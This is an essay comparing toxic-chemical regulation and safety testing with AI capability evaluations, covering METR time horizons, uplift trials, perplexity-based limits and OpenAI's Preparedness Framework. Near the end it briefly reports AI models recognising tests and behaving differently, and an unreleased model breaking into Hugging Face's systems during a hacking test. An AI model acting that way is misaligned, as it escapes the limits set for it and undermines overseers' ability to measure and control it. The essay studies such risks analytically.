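The most disputed countermeasure keeps a plant under the strict rules after its emissions drop below the threshold. Major sources of toxic air pollutants must match the cleanest plants in their industry. These standards often cut a plant's emissions below 10 tons, so it no longer meets the definition of a major source. In 1995 EPA decided that a plant that was a major source on its first compliance date would stay under the standard permanently, a policy that became known as "once in, always in".

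The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* explains how a plant could pollute more if it were allowed to leave the major-source category. Suppose a plant would emit 50 tons of a solvent a year without controls. The standard for major sources makes it capture 95%, so 2.5 tons escape. If it could leave the category by accepting a permit limit of 9.9 tons, it could save money by running its equipment less and capturing only about 80%. Its emissions would almost quadruple but stay below the threshold. The rules for smaller sources might not prevent this, because they are generally weaker and in some industries don't exist.

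EPA withdrew its "once in, always in" policy in 2018, on the grounds that the Clean Air Act defines a major source only by its emissions and sets no deadline for leaving that category. EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) made the change a formal rule. In its fact sheet, EPA (2020) argued that letting plants leave the category could also reduce pollution. Under the old policy, a plant emitting 12 tons had no regulatory reason to cut to 9.9, but it might do so if the cut would free it from the stricter rules.

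This is a reasonable argument, and the bunching in the permit data suggests that firms do respond to such incentives. But the incentive applies only to plants still above the threshold, and it ends once they reach 9.9 tons. Plants that the standards have already pushed far below the threshold have an incentive to raise their emissions again. The 2020 rule would increase toxic emissions by 919 to 1,258 tons a year, according to an EPA analysis reported by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Roughly 120 to 170 plants doing what the solvent plant does in the example would produce the same increase. *House Votes to Undo Industrial Air Pollution Protections*, from the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, calls the rule a loophole.

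As a compromise, EPA proposed in 2023 to let a plant leave the major category if it kept its controls or showed that its emissions would not rise above what the old standard allowed. Opponents had already questioned whether EPA had the legal power to stop a small source from increasing its emissions. EPA postponed the proposed conditions, and its *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) adopted a much narrower rule that kept plants under the strict standards only where EPA relied on those standards to control seven persistent pollutants, including mercury, PCBs and the dioxin TCDD.

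The 2024 rule lasted less than a year. Congress voted to cancel it, and President Trump signed the resolution on 20 June 2025. EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) restored the 2020 version and put the savings at $65.5 million a year. It gives no figure for any harm to health, because EPA considered the change a formality. States and environmental groups had sued over the 2020 rule in 2021, and the case was still undecided in February 2026. If the challengers lose, EPA will find it hard to bring back the 2024 protections, because an agency can't reissue a rule cancelled this way, or one that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

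## Substitute chemicals and biased safety tests

A firm can also escape a classification without changing how much it produces. It can replace the classified substance with a chemically similar one that regulators haven't assessed, or influence the test so that the substance looks safer than it is. Neither has to be deliberate evasion, since a firm may believe its substitute is safer, and a laboratory may use an insensitive strain of rat out of habit.

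### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in polycarbonate plastic, in the resins that line food cans and in the coating of till receipts. BPA weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. Canada announced a ban on baby bottles containing BPA in 2008, and the EU banned them in 2011. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) put BPA on its list of substances of very high concern.

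Many products then became "BPA-free", often because the manufacturer had switched to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF). *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* counts at least fifteen bisphenols, all of which share a pair of hydroxyphenol groups. A close relative is attractive to manufacturers because it can usually do the same job with little redesign. But the shared structure also helps these molecules bind to oestrogen receptors, so a substitute that works as well in a receipt is fairly likely to bind to them too.

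Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, found 32 studies of the two substitutes, 25 of them only on cells or other material outside a living animal. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, put the number of articles on BPA at about 1,000. Most of the studies on the substitutes measured hormonal activity and found it to be of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. On average, BPF was about as potent as BPA and BPS about a third as potent. The substitutes therefore seemed safer in large part because few people had studied them. ECHA added BPS to its list in January 2023, fifteen years after Canada's announcement.

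### From PFOA to GenX

PFOA is one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". Manufacturers used it for decades as a processing aid in making fluoropolymers such as Teflon. 3M announced in 2000 that it would phase PFOA out, and in 2006 the EPA started a programme to get the other major producers to do the same. The EU restricted it in 2017.

DuPont's replacement was a related compound, GenX. *GenX uptake by wheat and rice in flooded and non-flooded soils* explains that GenX seemed less likely to accumulate in the body, although data on how the body handles it were limited. Unlike BPS, GenX got a regulator's attention before it was widely used. According to *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, EPA considered GenX a safer substitute, and a 2009 order required the manufacturer to capture at least 99% of it from air emissions and wastewater.

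In 2015, GenX was found in the river below the plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina. The next year, water at a drinking-water intake 90 miles downstream contained up to 4,500 nanograms per litre. Pritchett, Rinsky and colleagues (2019) report in *Notes from the Field* that local health departments asked the state for guidance in June 2017, eight years after EPA's order. The contamination affected more than 200,000 people before the state stopped the discharges. Chemours, which had taken over the plant from DuPont, said the GenX in the river was mostly a by-product of another production line, which the order didn't cover. If so, the contamination was partly a failure to control exposure to a chemical the plant was already releasing, and the substitution was less to blame than people often assume.

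The 2016 peak was 450 times the drinking-water limit of 10 nanograms per litre that EPA set for GenX in 2024. In May 2025, EPA announced that it intended to withdraw this limit. It is still unclear how much safer GenX is than PFOA. EPA's older estimates of a tolerable daily dose were lower for GenX than for PFOA, but EPA has since cut its estimate for PFOA drastically.

### Regulating the whole group

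The obvious answer is to widen the legal definition to cover more chemicals at once. There are more than 4,700 PFAS, and no regulator can spend fifteen years on each. In 2023 five European governments proposed restricting almost any substance that contains a particular kind of fully fluorinated carbon atom. A company that replaced PFOA with GenX would still be restricted under such a rule, because it covers both. The company would have to find an alternative outside the group or qualify for an exemption.

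Manufacturers object that a group of chemicals defined by structure includes members that do little harm. Their main example is fluoropolymers, which are solid, very stable and made of molecules too large to pass easily into cells. Treating the coating on a medical implant like a contaminant in drinking water does seem odd. But factories have used PFOA, and later GenX, to make fluoropolymers, so making a harmless product can still pollute a river. An exemption for the product therefore needs conditions on how the factory makes it.

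The evidence on bisphenols partly supports both sides. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, a literature review, concludes that BPS is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system but seems less likely than other bisphenols to damage DNA. It finds that each bisphenol behaves somewhat differently in the body, as the industry argues, but still recommends putting BPS under the same legal restrictions as BPA.

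The EU's 2024 rules on materials that touch food are a compromise. They ban BPA and any other bisphenol officially classified in the most serious categories for cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction or hormone disruption. This spares the safer members of the group, but it also spares any bisphenol that hasn't been studied enough to classify, as was once true of BPS. A group ban based on structure alone would make manufacturers justify any exemption, whereas the EU's approach leaves the public with much of the risk from missing data.

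### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Group rules don't protect against false test results. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and household chemicals for their manufacturers. At its height, it did more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. The Amicus Journal (1983) reported that it produced 22,000 studies over a quarter of a century.

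In April 1976 an investigator from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited the laboratory because the results of its study of the painkiller naproxen looked unrealistic. The raw data often contained the entry "TBD/TDA", which the investigator later learned marked an animal whose body was too decomposed to examine. Former employees subsequently testified that staff had falsified data.

FDA audited 867 IBT studies and rejected 618 of them, or 71%. EPA found 801 tests on 140 chemicals invalid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983). Myers and colleagues report that the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. Tests could be invalid because of careless work or fraud, and an invalid test left it unknown whether the product was dangerous. EPA left most of the pesticides on sale while it waited for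 new tests, and in July 1983 gave the makers of 34 of them 90 days to show that the products were safe or promise to do so. That October, a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

### Inspectors and raw data

FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. EPA (1983) issued similar ones for pesticides and industrial chemicals, and explained that it had proposed them after learning of the allegations against IBT. The rules cover how a laboratory plans, records and stores a study. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025), a manual for its inspectors, shows how the pieces fit together:

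- A laboratory must keep a master schedule of its studies. Inspectors choose studies from it to audit, and check some of those the laboratory has marked as outside the rules. This makes it harder to run a study, dislike the result and lose it.
- A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work and reviews the final report.
- The laboratory archives the raw data, and inspectors compare these with the report. FDA advises them to go along, if possible, when staff fetch the records.
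- FDA aims to inspect about every two years, and normally arrives at commercial laboratories unannounced.

Retained raw data are the main safeguard against biased safety tests. Inspectors in the 1970s found that some laboratories had replaced dead animals without recording it. A summary table would never reveal this, but a file with each animal's number, weight and date of death might, for example by showing that a rat gained weight after its recorded death. These records are useful only if an outsider has the legal power to visit and inspect them.

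GLP also spread internationally. *35 Years of GLP in Germany* (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026) reports that 45 countries now take part in a system for accepting each other's data, so a regulator in one country often relies on inspectors in another. German authorities have carried out 1,968 inspections since 1990, returning to each laboratory about every three years, and laboratories must keep their archives for 15 years. Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, who work for the federal office that coordinates these inspections, regard the system as a success. They are probably right that it makes crude fraud much harder, but the number of inspections doesn't measure how much fraud is left.

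### Animals that don't respond

A laboratory can follow every Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rule and truthfully report that it found no harm, even if its experiment had little chance of finding any. Suppose a dose harms 10% of animals in a sensitive strain and 0.1% in a hardy one. A test on seven sensitive animals has a 48% chance of showing no harm. With 28 sensitive animals, that chance falls to 5%, but with 28 hardy animals it is 97%.

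Myers and colleagues accused the makers of BPA of relying on studies like this. The FDA and its European counterpart had judged BPA safe at the levels people encounter. They had given two industry-funded GLP studies more weight than hundreds of academic ones. One of the two used a strain of rat that, Myers and colleagues argued, responds to the synthetic oestrogen in contraceptive pills only at doses of at least 50 micrograms per kilogram a day, more than 100 times what a woman on the pill takes.

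The other study, on mice, included a *positive control*, a group given a substance known to cause the effect, to check that the experiment could detect it. This group received oestradiol, a natural oestrogen, at roughly 100 micrograms per kilogram a day. Myers and colleagues took this high dose as a sign that the mice were insensitive. BPA is typically about 1,000 times weaker than oestradiol at the main oestrogen receptor, so mice that need 100 micrograms of oestradiol to respond would need about 100 milligrams of BPA, far more than people take in.

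Rochelle Tyl, who directed both studies, replied point by point. Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, made four main arguments:

- The high dose of oestradiol was chosen to produce the full range of effects. A tenth of that dose had already enlarged the uterus in young mice.
- The animals ate the oestradiol in their food, as people do BPA. The studies that Myers and colleagues cited for comparison had used other oestrogens, injections, implants or cells in a dish.
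- A US government programme had detected the effects of other oestrogens in the supposedly insensitive type of rat.
- The rat study had 30 animals of each sex per group and the mouse study 28. The experiment that first reported enlarged prostates in mice at very low doses of BPA had six or seven males per group, and larger studies had failed to repeat it.

The first argument weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it. If the mice responded to about 10 micrograms of oestradiol, then by the same arithmetic they should respond to about 10 milligrams of BPA, still thousands of times what most people take in. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* also defends the choice of animals, and argues that the simplest explanation for finding no effect is that low doses of BPA have none.

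The failed attempts to repeat the prostate result show why this kind of dispute is hard to settle. Two industry-funded studies found no effect from BPA, but they also found none from their positive control, a low dose of the drug DES. A US government panel rejected both studies because an experiment that misses a known effect has failed. Tyl answered that Frederick vom Saal, whose laboratory had reported the original result, had recommended the DES dose, and that nobody else had reproduced an effect from it. The missing DES effect therefore shows that the experiments were faulty only if low doses of DES do enlarge the prostate. Vom Saal's laboratory later closed its colony of the original mice, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. Vom Saal also co-wrote the attack on Tyl's studies, so both sides were defending their own results.

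The US government then tried a joint programme, CLARITY-BPA, in which academic teams examined animals from the same experiment as a standard guideline study. The FDA concluded in 2018 that the guideline study showed minimal effects, while several of the academic teams reported effects at the lowest dose. The guideline study and the academic teams measured different things, which may matter more than the strain of animal. The European Food Safety Authority cut its BPA limit in 2023, based mainly on a change in immune cells in mice that standard reproduction studies don't measure. Germany's risk assessment institute doubted that the change showed harm to people.

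A prescribed protocol stops a company from choosing whichever animal or measurement suits it, and Tyl points out that laboratories must first show that a new measurement is reliable and linked to real harm. But if the protocol is insensitive, every company's tests can miss the same harm, and replacing the protocol is slow. Congress ordered new tests for hormone disruption in 1996, and Myers and colleagues complained that these had still not replaced the old ones twelve years later.

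A positive control at several doses would be an inexpensive safeguard, because it shows the smallest effect the experiment could have found. Tyl notes that the guidelines don't normally require one. Both sides should agree on the control and the doses before the experiment starts, or they will argue about them afterwards. The two camps were closer on GLP itself. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009, *Good Laboratory Practices*) accepted its original purpose of preventing fraud through record keeping. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010, *Good Laboratory Practices*), writing for trade associations that included the American Chemistry Council, agreed that regulators should also weigh studies done outside GLP.

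### One substance, several classifications

Even with honest data, someone has to turn the test results into a hazard category. In the EU, companies mostly do this themselves and report the outcome to a public inventory that ECHA runs, just as AI developers mostly test their own models. *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, states that the inventory contains many different classifications for most substances. It doesn't report how many of the differences are large enough to change a warning label.

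Some of the differences are legitimate, since two companies may sell the same substance with different impurities, or one as a powder and the other as a solution. Others are mistakes. HSA's *C&L Inventory*, from the Irish regulator, explains that software merges identical entries and nobody at ECHA checks them, so a typing error can appear as a separate classification. Companies probably also disagree honestly, because repeat rat tests often put a chemical in different categories. The spread of entries therefore doesn't by itself show that companies are choosing the mildest label they can defend. Product inspections give a clearer sign of poor compliance. In 2019 ECHA's *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* reported on checks across the EU, though that figure includes breaches unrelated to choosing a milder category.

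ECHA (2013) expected companies to converge on one or a few classifications per substance, and opened an online discussion room for each substance to help them agree. In 2022 the European Commission went further and proposed that a company departing from the most severe classification in the inventory should have to give its reasons. A Council of the European Union document records the objection that the inventory contains no studies, so a company can explain its own classification but usually can't tell why a competitor reached a stricter one. Asking for reasons would work better if companies also had to share the data behind their entries. Regulators can instead set one official classification for everyone, as the EU has for methanol, but they have to review the evidence for each substance separately.

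## AI tests that resemble dose-response studies

When a toxicologist tests bisphenol A, nobody has to ask what the dose is. AI evaluators have no natural equivalent, so they must choose what to vary, what counts as an effect and what to test. The measures closest to a toxicity test make very different choices:

| Measure | Dose | Response | Test animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD50 | Milligrams per kilogram | Death | A rat |
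| 50% time horizon | Time a skilled person needs for a task | The AI model fails | A task |
| Uplift trial | Access to an AI model | The person completes the task | A volunteer |
| Perplexity | None | Probability the model gives to the words that come next | A piece of unseen text |

### METR's 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed grading AI models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

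METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing share-trading strategies takes eight. METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks, timed them, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

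Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. METR fitted this curve to the results:

share of attempts that succeed = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

This is the logistic formula used earlier for the LD50, with failures in place of deaths and β as the slope. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

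The time-horizon curve slopes largely because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, much as an LD50 curve slopes because rats vary in hardiness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects both which tasks a model can do and how reliably it does them.

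Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The pace has since picked up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours, couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A toxicologist has the same problem when the highest dose kills hardly any rats, and solves it by testing a higher dose.

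METR updated the measure in November 2026 with much longer tasks, including some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the update, also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models were still improving exponentially on some tasks, but they were weaker on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

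### Slope

Like an LD50, a 50% horizon doesn't show how steep the curve is. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. This corresponds to a slope of about 2 on the scale used earlier for the LD50, which matches the shallower of the two hypothetical poisons' curves and is much shallower than the curves of most real poisons. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may therefore reach 80% success only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

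METR publishes the 80% figure as well, which helps, but both figures come from the middle of the curve. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another formula, in which a model has the same chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of a task. For a model with a two-hour horizon, success would then halve with every extra two hours:

| Time a skilled person needs | Success, logistic curve with β = 1 | Success, half-life curve |
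|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 91% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 20 hours | 9% | 0.1% |

The two curves are nearly the same on short tasks but differ almost a hundredfold on 20-hour ones. The difference matters for misuse because an attacker who can make many cheap attempts may need only one to work. But repeated attempts help only when failure is partly due to chance, and GPT-5's results suggest that some tasks are beyond a given model.

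Both formulas put this model's 99% horizon between one and two minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. To estimate them, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. Toxicologists have a similar difficulty estimating the dose that kills one animal in a hundred.

The slope criticism is weaker for comparisons between AI models, because there is little evidence so far that their slopes differ much. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) found that forcing all models to share one slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each model its own. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, confirmed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The shared slope may predict better only because there are too few tasks to measure each model's slope well. But if the slopes really are similar,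 ranking models by their midpoints loses little information.

The shape of the curve can also lower a model's headline number, the 50% horizon, when the model improves. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which can push the midpoint out to longer tasks. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

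### Variability

Karmaus and colleagues estimated that a single LD50 is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. The time horizon is somewhat less certain. METR says the choice of tasks alone often makes it uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours could plausibly have a true horizon of 6 or 24 hours.

To calculate these error bars, METR repeatedly draws a random set of task families from the originals, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. It refits the curve to each sample, and the error bars cover the middle 95% of the results. They account for chance in which tasks METR wrote, but not for errors in timing them. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a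 factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of zero or 60%.

A few tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. When it dropped the public ones, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how few tasks there are.

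AI testing has no equivalent of the 2,441 chemicals that laboratories have tested on rats more than once. Outsiders can reanalyse METR's published data, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but they can't easily rerun tasks that METR keeps private. The closest thing to a repeat test came in January 2026, when METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates mostly fell within the old error bars, which is mildly reassuring, but the bars were wide and many of the tasks were the same.

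Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the individual figures. Every model attempts the same tasks, much as Trevan tested each batch of insulin alongside a standard preparation, so an easy set of tasks raises every model's score. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident about the rate of growth than about any one model's horizon. This helps anyone tracking progress, but a regulator who wants extra safeguards at a horizon of, say, eight hours needs the actual number to be right.

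An LD50 is a dose, which is a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty, and a fairly uneven one. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long barely differ in difficulty for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

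### Transfer to real settings

The standard complaint about the LD50 that applies most strongly here is that rats may not predict what happens to people. METR's original tasks, unlike most real work, are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they were improving at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. METR has also found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

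A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds roughly to work that would take a capable new hire two hours but might take an experienced colleague 7 to 24 minutes. The figures could be very different in other fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

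Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be a poor measure of hazard. Toxicity tests on rats count deaths, which are a harm, but most of METR's tasks are ordinary technical work. A model that can do 12-hour programming tasks can probably do more damage than one that can only do 12-minute tasks, but the horizon doesn't measure whether it could shut down a hospital's network or help someone grow a pathogen. AI models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, a problem that animal tests don't have.

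### Uplift trials

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring harm. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a task with or without an AI model and compare how often each group succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps. The task can be a harmless stand-in that requires similar skills.

The nearest AI equivalent of a controlled toxicity study is a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without a model. The volunteers without the model are the control group, like undosed animals, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the more skilful people all end up in one group. A benchmark shows only that a model can answer questions about biology, and someone with a good answer may still fail in the lab.

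*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were novices who worked in a real laboratory, either with AI models or with only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a whole sequence of tasks. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% of those without.

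That works out at about four people with AI against five without. The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, but it couldn't have detected a moderate one. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% range from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which would nearly double the completion rate. Almost nobody in either group succeeded, and an experiment is most informative when about half the subjects respond, as with Trevan's mice.

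The individual tasks were easier and slightly more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five. On one, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped somewhat, but the data are compatible with no help.

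A positive control would make a result like this easier to interpret, as it would have in the dispute over bisphenol A. Some volunteers could work with an expert tutor. If they did no better than the internet group, the experiment was probably too short or too hard to detect any kind of help. Testing more than two levels of access would also help. Toxicologists give several doses, but an uplift trial often amounts to one dose and a control group, so it can't show whether a stronger model or more practice with it would have made a difference.

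The volunteers may also be less motivated than an attacker, and they have less time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' thresholds concern trained experts instead of novices, and a trial on novices provides little evidence about experts. Developers' policies usually refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without defining it, so even a precise estimate of 1.4 wouldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

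Uplift trials go out of date quickly because models change while researchers recruit people, train them in laboratory safety, run the experiment for weeks and analyse the results. Active Site's trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones by the time the results were public. People also get more skilled at using AI, so the same model might help a novice more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

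The control group's performance can also change. If the internet fills up with AI-written guides, people without a model do better, and the measured uplift of a new model can shrink even as the absolute danger grows. The Forum reports that some developers have responded by using a past year as the baseline. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. This keeps the baseline from changing, but it is hard to limit volunteers in an experiment to the internet of 2021. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time for measuring how much one more model adds to the risk.

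### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI has proposed a measure, perplexity, that requires far fewer resources than either of these. It measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first of two main training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

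The usual way to report it is as a loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next)

Perplexity is e raised to this loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. OpenAI measures loss on some of its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The article also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

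Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they had got better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of agreed limits in an essay on 30 November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither essay provides for outside checks.

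Measuring perplexity is more like predicting toxicity from a molecule's structure than like dosing rats, because there is no dose and nobody tries to do anything harmful. A developer can get the number before the second stage of training. The number also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two members of METR's staff who welcomed the data, one of whom called perplexity a natural metric for limits. But it also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about what a model at that level can do.

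Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Figures from the reply, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

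| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but very different scores. They resemble the two poisons with the same LD50, except that here the difference comes from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a worse problem for the proposal, because it has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable.

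Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Since OpenAI's test consists of code, a developer near the limit could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. This would raise the loss, but the finished model might be just as capable. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's values can't be compared directly, though the rates at which they fall can.

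The last drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, much as restrictions on bisphenol A pushed manufacturers towards bisphenol S. It is unclear how strong this effect would be, since developers already have good commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed, but weaker against using loss as an early warning within one company. If a new model's loss is far below its predecessor's, the company has good reason to expect new abilities and to test for them before going further, even if a steady loss proves nothing. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The reply also raises the possibility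 of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. This would address the gap in OpenAI's essays, since each company would otherwise calculate its own score from data that nobody else can see.

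## OpenAI's capability levels and the GPT-6 Astra decision

After testing a model, a developer has to decide what it must do in response to the results. OpenAI decides this under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. On 1 September 2026, it put a model, GPT-6 Astra, in the framework's top class for the first time. It released the model to the public two days later.

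### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers three "tracked categories" of ability, each with two levels:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training to make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
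| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Breaks into many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI rates an ability High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The first version of the scale also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they did not affect its decisions.

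An unreleased AI model can still need guarding because, unlike a poison in a sealed drum, it can sometimes get out without help. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. For AI, exposure therefore has to include what the model can reach by itself.

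### Severity as a condition of entry

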